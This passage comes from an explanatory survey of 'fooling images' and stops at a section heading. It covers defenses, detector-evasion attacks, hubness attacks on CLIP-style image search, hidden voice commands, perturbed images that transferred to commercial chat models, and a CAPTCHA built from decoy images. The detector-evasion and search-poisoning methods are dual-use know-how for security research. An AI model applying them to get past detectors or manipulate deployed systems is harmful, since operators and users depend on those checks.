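Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 88.0% for ACET under attack, using different training outliers and a different set of attacks. The fall to 4.6% illustrates why a defense that has survived known attacks may not be safe. ProoD's guarantee holds against any attack of this size, but 53.3% is barely better than guessing. On smooth noise, its guaranteed AUC was 38.2%, and an actual attack reduced the AUC to 38.8%. For a classifier trained on larger pictures of nine kinds of animal, the guaranteed AUC was between 57.5% and 67.4% when the images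 to reject were flowers, cars and aircraft. Meinke and colleagues add that no current method, including theirs, gives a useful bound on the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, which is what a user would need.

These guarantees also cover only a tiny part of the space that a search for fooling images can reach. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and a change of up to 0.01 either way spans 2% of each value's range. A region of that size takes up 0.02³⁰⁷² of the space of possible pictures, or about one part in 10⁵²¹⁹. This fraction overstates the problem, because the training also lowered confidence near pictures the network had never seen. But the methods don't guarantee that every picture the network labels with confidence is recognizable, and a search can start from a blank image and make any change that raises confidence.

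### Judging the picture by its probability

Nguyen and colleagues suggested using a generative model to estimate p(image) and discounting the classifier's confidence when that probability is low. They couldn't test this, because the generative models of the time did not work well on collections like ImageNet.

Better models revealed a problem with the idea itself, which is that a model can give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that calculates p(image) exactly, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on images of house numbers, which it had never seen. The model needed an average of 3.46 bits per value to describe the photographs and 2.39 bits to describe the house numbers,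 where fewer bits mean a higher probability. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference makes a typical house number about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as probable as a typical photograph. The same error occurred with two other types of generative model, and with models trained on clothing, faces and ImageNet. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher probability.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the variance of the pixel values. A simple model shows how low variance can raise the probability density. If each of the 3,072 values independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest for a featureless picture in which every value equals its average. That picture's density is about e¹⁵³⁶, or 10⁶⁶⁷, times that of a typical sample, but sampling would practically never produce it. A high density therefore doesn't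 mean that a picture is typical of the training data. The nearly black images from the one-pixel search might pass such a test for the same reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues found the same weakness in PixelCNN++, another generative model. It detected bell-curve noise perfectly, but its AUC was only 44.2% for two-valued static and 15.8% for house numbers. Outlier exposure raised these to 56.5% and 75.8%. A generative model can therefore benefit from examples of what to reject, although much of its appeal was that it would not need them.

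### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses gradient steps to find the small change to each photograph that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to label the altered photograph correctly.

A linear classifier with two labels shows why this might also affect fooling images. As in the example of the gray picture, changing every pixel value by up to ε can shift the lead by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so each weight wᵢ adds ε × |wᵢ| to the possible shift. If photographs of the two categories differ by an average of D in pixel value i, the weight can add at most |wᵢ| × D/2 to the average lead. This gain is larger than the possible shift from that weight only if D is greater than 2ε. Training against the worst changes therefore favors weights on pixels where the categories clearly differ, and it removes many of the small weights whose combined effect would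 let a nearly invisible pattern change the label. A search that follows the remaining weights has to make visible changes.

Deep networks show a similar effect. Gradient ascent on a robust classifier tends to produce recognizable objects, so confidence and recognizability are more closely linked. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras, Tran and others also used gradient ascent to fill in missing parts of pictures, sharpen small images and turn one kind of object into another. They needed only one adversarially trained classifier per image collection and no separate image generator. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a robust classifier's gradients guided an image generator to better pictures than an ordinary classifier's gradients did.

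Researchers disagree about the reason. *MAGIC* (2022) mentions two proposals: that adversarial training makes a network learn more high-level features, and that it keeps the gradients closer to the space of natural images. If the second is right, fooling images would be more likely to survive the training, because a search that doesn't follow the gradient could still find them.

Borji's results appear to count against adversarial training as a defense. The attack that greatly changes a photograph while keeping its label succeeded every time against an adversarially trained network that labeled 45% of perturbed images correctly. Across several defenses, resistance to small changes was almost uncorrelated with resistance to this attack. However, the attack counts as a success whenever the label survives, even if people can still recognize the object. On an adversarially trained network, the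 change might well leave the object visible or even exaggerate it. The pilot with five people doesn't settle this, because it used images made for an ordinary network. Golan and colleagues made unreadable pictures for pairs of adversarially trained classifiers, which is stronger evidence that fooling images still exist after such training.

### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A separate detector can screen pictures without changing the classifier. Borji tested three detectors on CIFAR-10 photographs that had been turned into colored noise but still received the same label from the classifier. The first checks whether the highest softmax probability is low. The second, the energy score, takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw scores, so it measures their overall level, which softmax discards. The third, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far the network's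 internal activations are from their usual values for training photographs, relative to the normal spread of those values.

With thresholds that wrongly reject 5% of ordinary photographs, the softmax and energy detectors caught none of the altered images, and the Mahalanobis detector caught all of them. The energy detector failed because a search that drives up one label's raw score usually raises the overall level of the raw scores too. The Mahalanobis detector uses the network's internal activity, which gives more information because the search did nothing to keep it normal. This advantage depends on the network, however. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43% to 50% of the images.

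Borji then gave the search a reason, by having it minimize

penalty for losing the label + λ × distance from normal internal activity

Detection fell from 100% to 0% even with λ as low as 0.001. The classifier still gave every image the same label, and the images were as far from the original photographs as before. They also evaded a second Mahalanobis detector that Borji fitted on separate data. An attacker therefore needs to know what kind of detector is in use, but not its exact settings.

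*TriScore* (2026) reports a similar test on perturbed images, using a detector that combines the energy score with two other signals. The table gives the share of images that were both mislabeled and undetected, again at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the classifier only | 77.0% | 44.7% | 33.2% | 16.3% |
| On classifier and detector | 96.0% | 97.2% | 86.5% | 99.3% |

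Swin-T looked the safest of the four networks, but it was the easiest to attack once the attack took the detector into account. Success fell to between 15% and 31% when the attack put too much weight on evading the detector. At least 99% of the images optimized against TriScore also evaded five standard detectors that the attack had not targeted. Borji's test is closer to the case of fooling images, because perturbed photographs start out looking ordinary, but both detectors failed for the same reason.

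Training a detector against attacks, known as adversarial training, preserves some of its ability to detect outliers under attack. *RODEO* (2025) generates outliers that resemble the training data and applies adversarial training to the detector. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 87.4% without an attack and 70.2% under a strong one, compared with 93.1% and 0.0% for the same method without adversarial training. Its AUC under attack also varied by dataset, at 94.6% on MNIST but only 14.9% on a collection of industrial products. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses adversarial training and reports that training against one type of attack gave some protection against others. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), methods with guaranteed robustness still did worse than adversarial training when an attacker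 could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, a commonly used limit.

As of late 2026, a classifier or detector can learn to reject fooling images from a generator it has seen, and may also catch others that weren't designed to evade it. None of these methods reliably stops someone who can query both the classifier and the detector while searching for such images. Fooling the system is harder for someone who must make the images in advance without access to it, such as a CAPTCHA designer whose decoys must get past a solver's filter.

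## What could an attacker do with fooling images?

Nguyen and colleagues listed several ways to exploit fooling images. An intruder might present static to a security system in place of a face, a fingerprint or a voice, and people nearby might not notice anything wrong. A web page might have a background pattern that visitors overlook but that leads an image-based search engine to file the page under an unrelated topic. They also mentioned driverless cars, where a false recognition could have serious consequences. They tested none of these ideas, but other researchers have since tested something close to most of them. The fullest evidence concerns image search.

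### How CLIP ranks pictures

A search engine has to rank pictures for whatever phrase a user types, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't do. CLIP can, because it scores how well any caption fits any picture. It consists of two networks, one for text and one for images, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture and its own caption get embeddings that point in similar directions, while mismatched pairs point in different ones. If g(x) is the embedding of picture x and f(c) that of caption c, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

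s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ × ‖f(c)‖)

A score of 1 means the caption and picture vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the caption and picture are unrelated. In practice, even a caption that fits well scores only about 0.3. The search engine answers a query by scoring it against every stored picture and returning those with the highest scores.

Image search makes a new kind of attack possible, in which a single picture could come first in searches for a thousand different labels. A classifier would give that picture a low softmax confidence for each label, because it compares the labels with each other and the picture matches them all equally well. A search engine compares pictures for one phrase at a time, so matching the other labels wouldn't lower the picture's rank.

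### One picture for many searches

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, tried to make such pictures. For a set C of captions, they looked for the picture x that makes

the smallest s(x, c) among all captions c in C

as large as possible. The average score would be a poor target. A picture that scores 0.6 on half of the captions and 0.1 on the rest averages 0.35, more than a typical correct match, but it would lose half of the searches. Freiberger and colleagues therefore had the search work on whichever caption currently had the lowest score.

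Freiberger and colleagues used three search methods. Gradient ascent from random pixels produced a picture that people can't recognize. The second method, evolutionary search, doesn't handle as many values as a picture has pixels well, so they evolved the input to part of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which turned 7,056 numbers into a picture of 336 by 336 pixels. The last method, projected gradient descent, also follows the gradient, but it starts from an existing picture and changes no pixel value by more than 15 of the 255 brightness steps. People still see the original subject, so the results are perturbed images rather than fooling images.

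The first test used the titles of ten famous paintings. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The picture from gradient ascent scored 0.54 or 0.55 with each of the ten titles, the perturbed picture 0.45 to 0.49, and the evolved picture 0.32 to 0.38. Random noise never scored above 0.18, so a picture doesn't score high merely because it is meaningless.

Freiberger and colleagues then targeted the names of 25 random ImageNet categories and compared each picture with the 1,250 validation photographs in those categories, 50 per category. The picture from gradient ascent outscored all but one of the photographs (99.92%), the perturbed picture outscored 99.76% and the evolved picture 97.92%. The three pictures also outscored between 74% and 89% of the photographs in the 975 categories whose names the search had not targeted.

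The researchers suggest that this happens because many of the other names are related to the targeted ones. To test this, they made a picture for each of four nouns, such as "dog" and "musical instrument", that targeted half of the noun's subtypes. With a few exceptions, the pictures scored only slightly lower on the other half. The effect therefore spreads to related words, though this test doesn't show that the words have to be related.

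### The gap between pictures and captions

Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to a gap in CLIP's embedding space, where captions occupy one region and photographs another. The gap limits how close a photograph can come to its own caption, but it need not limit an artificial picture. If the picture's embedding lands among the captions, it can be closer to all of them than their matching photographs are.

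Measurements by Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, show how this could work. They used ImageBind, a relative of CLIP that also handles sound. The average cosine between two random captions was 0.219, and between a random picture and a caption only 0.014. A picture and its own caption averaged 0.311. Now consider the direction of the average of a large number of captions. If every two captions have cosine r, this central direction has a cosine with each caption of

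r / √r = √r

because the average has length √r and its product with each caption is r. For r = 0.219 the formula gives 0.47, and Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. A picture that pointed in the central direction would therefore fit a typical caption better than the correct photograph does, whatever the caption was about.

Zhang and colleagues altered photographs to point toward the center of 100 random captions, changing no pixel value by more than 16 brightness steps. They then used 25,000 captions to search a collection of 5,000 photographs. On average, one altered photograph came first for more than 21,000 of the captions, while no unaltered photograph came first for more than 102. A picture can therefore rank first in unrelated searches, so related words are probably only part of the reason the pictures made by Freiberger and colleagues did well on names they weren't made to target.

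The gap should matter less when the query is a picture, since both embeddings then lie in the same region. Zhang and colleagues tested this with bird photographs. Depending on the model, an altered photograph came first in 4% to 20% of these searches, compared with 62% to 98% of the searches by caption. The two tests used different collections, but the difference is large and fits the explanation.

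### Closing the gap and filtering the pictures

If the gap is the cause, narrowing it should help. Freiberger and colleagues moved all caption embeddings and all picture embeddings toward each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their averages, which halved that distance. They chose this amount to preserve as much of the model's accuracy as possible. The table gives the share of real photographs that each picture outscored for the 25 targeted names.

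| Search method | Original picture, original model | Original picture, shifted model | New picture, shifted model | New picture, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent from noise | 99.92% | 3.20% | 63.20% | 76.64% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% | 48.56% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% | 52.88% |

The shift made the existing pictures almost useless. But new pictures made against the shifted model still outscored 39% to 63% of the photographs, and they did even better on the original model. An attacker who doesn't know whether a search engine applies the shift could therefore make pictures against the shifted model and lose only part of the effect. The results support the idea that the gap is a cause of the weakness. However, half of the gap remains after the shift, and it is unclear whether that half or something else causes the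 remaining weakness.

Freiberger and colleagues also trained a separate network to detect perturbed pictures of this kind, and it distinguished them from untouched photographs with 99.01% accuracy. But half of the test pictures were attacks, whereas almost all pictures in a real collection are ordinary. If the detector errs equally often on both kinds, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million ordinary pictures. The researchers trained and tested it only on attacks made with projected gradient descent, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect unrecognizable images. Static may be easier to detect, but they didn't test this.

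Another defense lowers the score of any picture that ranks high for many typical queries. Zhang and colleagues found that it cut their general-purpose pictures' share of first places from 85% to zero, but pictures aimed at one group of related captions still came first for 95% of the captions in that group. The defense also takes a lot of computation, since the operator has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adds a picture.

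### Attacking an unknown search engine

The attack also works on BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that, like CLIP, match pictures with text. Freiberger and colleagues made perturbed pictures for both models, and the pictures clearly outscored the real photographs. A version of CLIP with a convolutional image network was less vulnerable, and its perturbed pictures scored only about as high as the photographs. The researchers made separate pictures for each model, so this experiment doesn't show that one picture would work on several.

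Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by making photographs to fool three models at once and trying them on a fourth. The photographs ranked first for about 77% of captions on ImageBind and 76% on one version of CLIP. But ImageBind contains the image network of that version of CLIP, so each had a near-copy among the three models used to make the photographs. On the two models without a near-copy, the photographs ranked first for 0.2% of captions or less.

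They also attacked an image-search application from Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. The application used a variant of CLIP that they couldn't inspect, so they worked with a public version. The altered photograph came first in 7.5% of searches and among the top five in 31.7%. The collection held about 200 pictures, so chance would give 0.5% and 2.5%. The attack worked on a realistic system, though far less well than on a known model. None of these experiments tested a pattern behind the text of a web page.

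### Road signs

A driverless car might react to a traffic sign that isn't there. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) made false signs to fool a small classifier that distinguished 43 types of traffic sign. They either slightly changed a familiar logo or started with a blank colored disk and used a search to choose the colors inside a shape, such as a heart or the words "Hello, World!". To make the signs work outdoors, they optimized them over random changes in brightness, size and viewing angle.

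The researchers printed two signs of each type as posters about 76 centimeters wide, put them beside a road and drove toward them at about 16 kilometers per hour with a camera behind the windshield. The system gave the painted disks the intended label in 96.5% of the frames in which it detected a sign, and the logos in 52.5%. When the researchers ran a second classifier on the same videos, the rate was 97.7% for the best painted disk and 32.7% for the best logo.

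The results on the second classifier are less alarming than they sound, because the high figure comes from a sign that the researchers had picked for its performance. In a larger test on digital images, only 3.3% of the painted disks and 14.3% of the logos fooled the classifier. The researchers also tested only sign recognition, and a car can check its camera's output against other sensors. The signs aren't fooling images in the strict sense, since a passerby sees a logo or a decorated disk, but like fooling images, they show nothing on the classifier's list.

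### Commands that sound like noise

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) is the closest match to the prediction about voices. Speech recognizers of that time cut a recording into frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduced each frame to a few numbers that describe its main frequencies. The recognizers did not use the rest of the sound, although people may need it to understand the words. Carlini and colleagues calculated these numbers for spoken commands and built new sounds from the numbers alone.

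The attack had mixed results against Google's speech recognizer, whose workings the researchers didn't know. Phones recognized the distorted "OK Google" in 95% of trials, while people understood it 22% of the time. People understood 94% of the distorted versions of "Call 911", while phones recognized only 40%. The researchers had thought this recording was unintelligible, probably because they judged it by ear while already knowing the phrase.

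They could do much better with full knowledge of an open-source recognizer, CMU Sphinx. Instead of starting from a recording, they searched directly for a sound that Sphinx would transcribe as the command, using about four frames of audio for each speech sound, compared with around a dozen in human speech. Making one command took 32 hours, partly because the search repeatedly played the sound through a loudspeaker and corrected for the distortion. Sphinx then transcribed it correctly in 82 of 100 plays. People made 377 attempts to write down such commands, and one was right. In another test, they placed a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

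*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) reports using unintelligible audio to attack both systems that recognize words and systems that recognize speakers. The attacks succeeded on all 12 systems tested, seven of them commercial.

Later products resisted such attacks better. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) repeated both kinds of attack. When the experimenters uploaded the reconstructed commands as files, the speech services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft each recognized nine or ten out of ten. When they played the same commands through a loudspeaker, five voice assistants each recognized between zero and two. One likely reason for the difference is that assistants ignore noisy input to avoid switching on by accident. The commands that worked were partly intelligible by an automatic measure, and the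 least intelligible sounds in the study failed on every system.

The face and fingerprint experiments that these papers describe are further from the original prediction. Sitawarin and colleagues mention an attack on face recognition with patterned glasses, but the wearer's face is still visible. Freiberger and colleagues borrowed their evolutionary method from work on synthetic fingerprints that match many people's real ones. Those pictures came from a fingerprint generator, so they don't test whether a scanner would accept static.

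### Current vision-language models

A chat model that answers questions about pictures doesn't have to choose from a list of labels, so it can describe static as static. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of true fooling images on such models. The closest tests use perturbed photographs. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to fool public versions of CLIP and found that the same pictures also fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. When the aim was to make a model misidentify a person or overlook explicit content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Unrecognizable pictures designed on CLIP might therefore fool these models too, but a perturbed photograph has an advantage over static because it already looks like something the model should describe.

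A model's stated or measured confidence may not be a reliable safeguard. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes small changes to pictures that target the confidence estimates of four open models but leave their answers the same.

Newer models have also become much better at recognizing objects in pictures that people find difficult. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) heavily distorted photographs for *LAION-C*, for example by rebuilding them from tiles of other pictures, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. But every photograph contained a real object, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model that is good at finding hidden objects also reports objects in pictures that contain none.

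### When noise helps an attacker

Static is useful to an attacker when people might intervene if they understood what was happening. Someone who overhears a spoken command can cancel it, but most listeners in the test by Carlini and colleagues didn't recognize the hidden command as speech. Static also works for an attacker who only wants to do damage. Freiberger and colleagues point out that a large number of unrecognizable pictures could fill a search engine's results with nonsense, or push pictures on a censored topic out of sight. Search engines collect pictures from the web automatically, so nobody needs to look at them before they are added.

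The same static exposes an attack once a person looks at it. A user who searches for shoes and gets colored noise knows something is wrong, and an operator can delete the picture. Static is also useless for advertising or misinformation, because those pictures need a readable message. Someone holding a sheet of static up to a camera at a guarded door may attract attention even if no one knows what the sheet does.

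In image search, an attacker gains little by using an unrecognizable image instead of a slightly altered photograph, unless the aim is to make the results useless. Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured how often their altered photographs came first when they allowed larger changes. The photographs came first 63% of the time with a limit of 8 brightness steps, 85% with 16 and 91.5% with 64. An attacker can therefore come first in most searches with a photograph that still looks almost normal.

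## How would a CAPTCHA built from fooling images work?

People can see that static is meaningless, which is a drawback for most attackers but useful in a CAPTCHA, because human visitors should skip the meaningless pictures that a program selects. Hitaj, Hitaj and colleagues (2020) designed a test on this principle in *Capture the Bot* and named it CAPTURE, for "CAPtcha Technique Uniquely REsistant". Zhang and Zhou (2025) used the same name in *CAPTURE* for an unrelated collection of existing CAPTCHAs on which they tested vision-language models.

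Most CAPTCHAs that exploit classifiers' mistakes use text or pictures that people can still recognize. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) lists eight such designs. Seven add perturbations to letters or photographs so that the program trying to pass the test misses the right answer. Only CAPTURE uses pictures that people can't recognize. They serve as decoys that lead the program to select something wrong.

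### The grid and the threat model

The published example is a three-by-three grid of pictures, a format familiar from Google's reCAPTCHAv2. The instruction is "Select all the choices that show a real image of THEATER CURTAINS". Only the picture in the bottom right corner is a photograph of a theater curtain. Two others are CPPN images that several ImageNet classifiers label "theater curtain" with high confidence, and the remaining six are neither. A person passes by selecting only the curtain photograph. A solver that selects every picture its classifier labels "theater curtain" also selects the two CPPN images and fails.

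Hitaj and colleagues' threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker, is that the solver has one or more good classifiers trained on the categories in the challenge. The solver can also interpret the written instruction, and it selects pictures based on the labels its classifiers return. But its makers know nothing about how the challenges are generated.

The last assumption favors the designer, because a solver whose makers knew about decoys could first screen out pictures that don't look like photographs and then classify the rest. Hitaj and colleagues mention this possibility and propose adding perturbations to the genuine photographs to make them harder to tell from the decoys, but they don't report testing it.

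### Which fooling images work as decoys?

A decoy has to fool a classifier that the designer has never seen, at whatever size the picture reaches the solver. Hitaj and colleagues tried all three methods that Nguyen and colleagues had used, changing each to search for pictures that fool several networks at once.

Direct encoding failed to produce fooling images for some of the categories tried, and resizing or blurring was enough to spoil the images it did produce. Blurring may spoil them because their changes are independent from pixel to pixel. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbors shrinks such changes to about a third of their size, but it hardly affects a stripe 20 pixels wide.

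Gradient ascent produced images that most of the networks used in the search labeled with more than 99% confidence, but the images transferred poorly to other networks and stopped working when enlarged from 224 to 299 pixels a side. A web page shows the same picture at different sizes on a phone and on a monitor, so Hitaj and colleagues considered the method impractical. The sensitivity to size may also explain part of the poor transfer. Two of the six networks in the study, Inception v3 and Xception, normally take images 299 pixels a side, and the other four take 224. An image that stops working when enlarged can't fool both groups, even if they respond to the same patterns.

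CPPN images fooled many networks with high confidence and withstood common kinds of image processing, so Hitaj and colleagues chose them for the example grid. Generating them takes a lot of computation, and the amount varies widely between categories. A website could prepare a store of decoys in advance and draw on it for each new challenge. However, Reddy and Cheng (2024) note in *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* that attackers can exhaust a CAPTCHA that relies on a database of prepared answers. An attacker who has collected most of the decoys can recognize them without classifying anything, and the website would have to repeat the computation to replace them.

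### The test on a sixth network

Hitaj and colleagues measured how well fooling images transfer between six ImageNet networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, Inception v3, Xception and MobileNet. They set one network aside, evolved 200 CPPN images that fooled the other five, and ran the sixth on those images. They repeated this with each network in turn, producing 1,200 images in total. On average, the images fooled the network that had been set aside about 70% of the time, with a confidence above 95%.

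The images that Nguyen and colleagues made to fool a single network fooled a network of a different design only about a fifth of the time. Searching against five networks probably explains much of the improvement. Hitaj and colleagues still concluded that the images need to transfer better, although their introduction describes fooling images as highly transferable.

The average probably overstates how well the decoys would do against a network with an unfamiliar design. VGG19 is VGG16 with three more layers, and Xception is based on the Inception design. Whenever the researchers set aside one of these four networks, a close relative remained among the five they used to make the images. Near-copies also inflated the transfer results for image search. Hitaj and colleagues don't give a separate figure for each network for the fooling images, so the 70% average could mean that the images fooled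 all six about equally well, or that they fooled the four with relatives 95% of the time and the other two only 20% of the time.

The test also held out only one network at a time, but the threat model allows a solver to use several classifiers. Such a solver could select a picture only when two held-out networks agree, and nobody measured how often a decoy would fool both.

### Adversarial patches and the combined version

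Hitaj and colleagues also made a version with adversarial patches instead of fooling images. In their example, the visitor must select every picture that shows a flagpole. Patches on the flagpole photographs make classifiers label them as a camera or a hammer, and patches on the other photographs make classifiers label those as a flagpole. An automated solver is therefore likely to miss the right pictures and select wrong ones. People can still see the flagpoles because the patches don't cover anything important.

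The researchers tested the patches the same way as the fooling images, with 200 patches for each set of five networks. They pasted the patches at random onto 500 pictures, at sizes from 10% to 100% of the picture's width. At about 60% of the width, the patches fooled the sixth network almost every time. The researchers say a patch this size covers slightly more than a quarter of the picture, but a patch with 60% of the picture's width and height covers 36% of its area. Patches were also easier to produce than CPPN images.

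A third version puts fooling images and patched photographs in the same grid. Hitaj and colleagues call it far more robust than either technique alone, because the solver has to deal with both. That is plausible, but they tested the security of each technique only separately.

### How often would a solver pass?

The transfer tests concern single pictures. Hitaj and colleagues did not run a complete solver on complete challenges, so we have to estimate how often one would pass. Take a grid with one genuine photograph and two decoys, and assume that the solver never selects any of the other six pictures. If it recognizes the photograph with probability a, and each decoy fools it with probability t independently of the other, then

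pass rate = a × (1 − t) × (1 − t)

Hitaj and colleagues put the solver's accuracy on ordinary photographs at 80%. With that and the 70% transfer rate, the pass rate is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 7.2%. The probability of passing at least once in ten tries is

1 − (1 − 0.072)¹⁰ ≈ 53%

Assuming independence favors the designer. Both decoys come from the same search against the same networks, so a solver that resists one may well resist the other. In the extreme case, where the decoys always succeed or fail together, the pass rate is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, and the probability of passing within ten tries is about 94%. The table shows other cases.

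| Decoys in the grid | Passes on one try | Passes within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Two, each fooling the solver 20% of the time, independently | 51% | 99.9% |
| Two, each 70%, always together | 24% | 94% |
| Two, each 70%, independently | 7.2% | 53% |
| Two, each 90%, independently | 0.8% | 8% |
| Four, each 70%, independently | 0.6% | 6% |

The 20% case matters because someone who builds a solver can choose its network. Suppose the transfer rates were 95% for four of the networks and 20% for the other two, as in the illustration above. A solver using one of the first four would pass 0.2% of the time, and a solver using one of the other two would pass 51% of the time. The average pass rate would be 17%, but an attacker who tried several networks would soon settle on one of the two with the higher pass rate. The lowest transfer rate to any good network therefore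 matters more to a designer than the average transfer rate.

These pass rates, 7.2% and 24%, are high by the usual standards for CAPTCHAs. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) cite a design goal that programs should succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They consider this too ambitious and count a CAPTCHA as broken once a solver gets at least 1% right on a test set of at least 1,000 unseen challenges. Hitaj and colleagues claim that their features reduce the networks' accuracy almost to zero, which fits the large patches but not fooling images with a 70% transfer rate.

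More decoys would help only if they failed independently. In that case, four would bring the pass rate below 1%, and meeting the goal of one in 10,000 would take eight, which would fill the grid along with the photograph. If the decoys always succeed or fail together, the pass rate stays at 24% even with eight.

The CAPTCHA must also resist random guessing. If every grid had exactly one right picture, a program that picked one at random would pass 11% of the time, more often than the solver with the classifier in the independent case. The designer therefore has to vary the number of right pictures. If every nonempty selection is equally likely to be the right answer, a random guess succeeds on average once in 511 tries.

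Bursztein and colleagues add that websites usually limit the number of attempts from one internet address, and that a solver can respond by answering only the challenges it is confident about. They therefore measure both how many challenges a solver answers and how many of those answers are right. A CAPTURE solver that knows each challenge has one right picture could answer only when its classifier gives the requested label to exactly one picture. If the decoys succeeded or failed independently, this solver would answer about 16% of the challenges and get 46% of those right. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would answer 24% and get all of them right. A limit on wrong answers would do little against such a solver unless the website also limited how often a visitor can ask for a new challenge.

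A website could also require two passes in a row. This would lower a bot's pass rate from 7.2% to 0.5% if the two decoys in each grid worked independently, and from 24% to 6% if they always succeeded or failed together. The inconvenience to human visitors would depend on how often they fail.

The 80% starting point also needs checking. Hitaj and colleagues say all the networks have a published accuracy above 80% and are the best available. But Keras, a software library that distributes trained copies of them, lists lower accuracies on the ImageNet validation photographs.

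| Network | First answer right | Right label among first five |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 70.4% | 89.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.3% | 90.1% |
| VGG19 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| ResNet50 | 74.9% | 92.1% |
| Inception v3 | 77.9% | 93.7% |
| Xception | 79.0% | 94.5% |

None of the six networks reaches 80% accuracy with its first answer, so the claim holds only if a network is counted as correct when the right label is among its first five answers. More accurate networks existed by 2020, such as EfficientNetB7, which Keras lists at 84.3% for first answers.

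With the six networks' average first-answer accuracy of 74%, the correction lowers the pass rate for independent decoys only slightly, from 7.2% to 6.7%. Even a solver that always recognized the photograph would pass only 9% of the time. Accuracy on the photograph may be higher than the published figures, because the solver is given the label to look for and doesn't have to choose among 1,000. Most of the uncertainty in the pass rate comes from the transfer rate and from whether decoys fail together.

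### How well did people do?

Hitaj and colleagues asked 113 people to solve ten challenges each, similar to the three examples.

| Version | Success rate | Failures per 100 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images as decoys | 96.5% | 3.5 |
| Adversarial patches | 86% | 14 |
| Both | 92.3% | 7.7 |

A common goal, which Reddy and Cheng repeat, is for people to solve at least 90% of challenges. The version with fooling images comfortably meets this goal, but the version with patches does not. If people's mistakes are independent, about 93% would pass two challenges in a row with fooling images, 85% with the combination and 74% with patches.

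Hitaj and colleagues cite these success rates as evidence that the combination gives a better user experience than either technique alone. But people failed more than twice as often with the combination as with fooling images alone, so adding patches made the test harder for them. Participants did say that the odd pictures helped them answer faster because they could discard them at once, which supports using fooling images but not adding patches.

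The fooling images gave the best results with people, but patches did better in the transfer test. The paper does not state how large the patches were in the test with people, so we can't tell how comparable the two sets of patch results are. A patch at 60% of the image's width fools nearly every network, but patches that large may also have caused some of the failures in the test with people.

The paper describes the challenges as quick to solve but gives no solving times. It also doesn't report how the challenges were divided among the three versions. Of the 113 participants, 72 were between 21 and 30 years old. Participants found CAPTURE easier than other picture CAPTCHAs, but they were comparing it with ones they remembered because the study didn't include an ordinary CAPTCHA.

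*Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports that paid online workers solved 91.25% of its 400 perturbed text CAPTCHAs, taking 8.5 seconds on average. The paper compares this with 89.8% and 7.5 seconds for ordinary text CAPTCHAs, but the figures for ordinary CAPTCHAs come from earlier research with different participants.

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) provides the best comparison with picture CAPTCHAs in use on websites. People got about 81% of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges right and took 15 to 26 seconds. On hCaptcha, a competing service, they got between 71% and 81% right. CAPTURE's 96.5% is much higher. Its design may be easier for people, since the decoys allow the designer to use clear photographs for the right answers, but the two studies also had different participants and conditions.

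The setting of a CAPTCHA study can affect its results. Searles and colleagues asked half of their participants to solve CAPTCHAs and the other half to create accounts, with a CAPTCHA at the end of each form. For one type of CAPTCHA, the second group took 57.5% longer on average. The participants in the CAPTURE study knew that the CAPTCHAs were the task, so they may have paid more attention than someone who wants to buy a ticket.

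Some of the mistakes came from people who had not read the instruction carefully. Hitaj and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because a website normally offers another challenge after a failure. At a success rate of 96.5%, 99.9% of people would pass within two tries, again if mistakes are independent. However, in the survey by Reddy and Cheng, 19% of online workers and 7% of university students reported having left a web page after failing a CAPTCHA once.

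### The wording of the instruction

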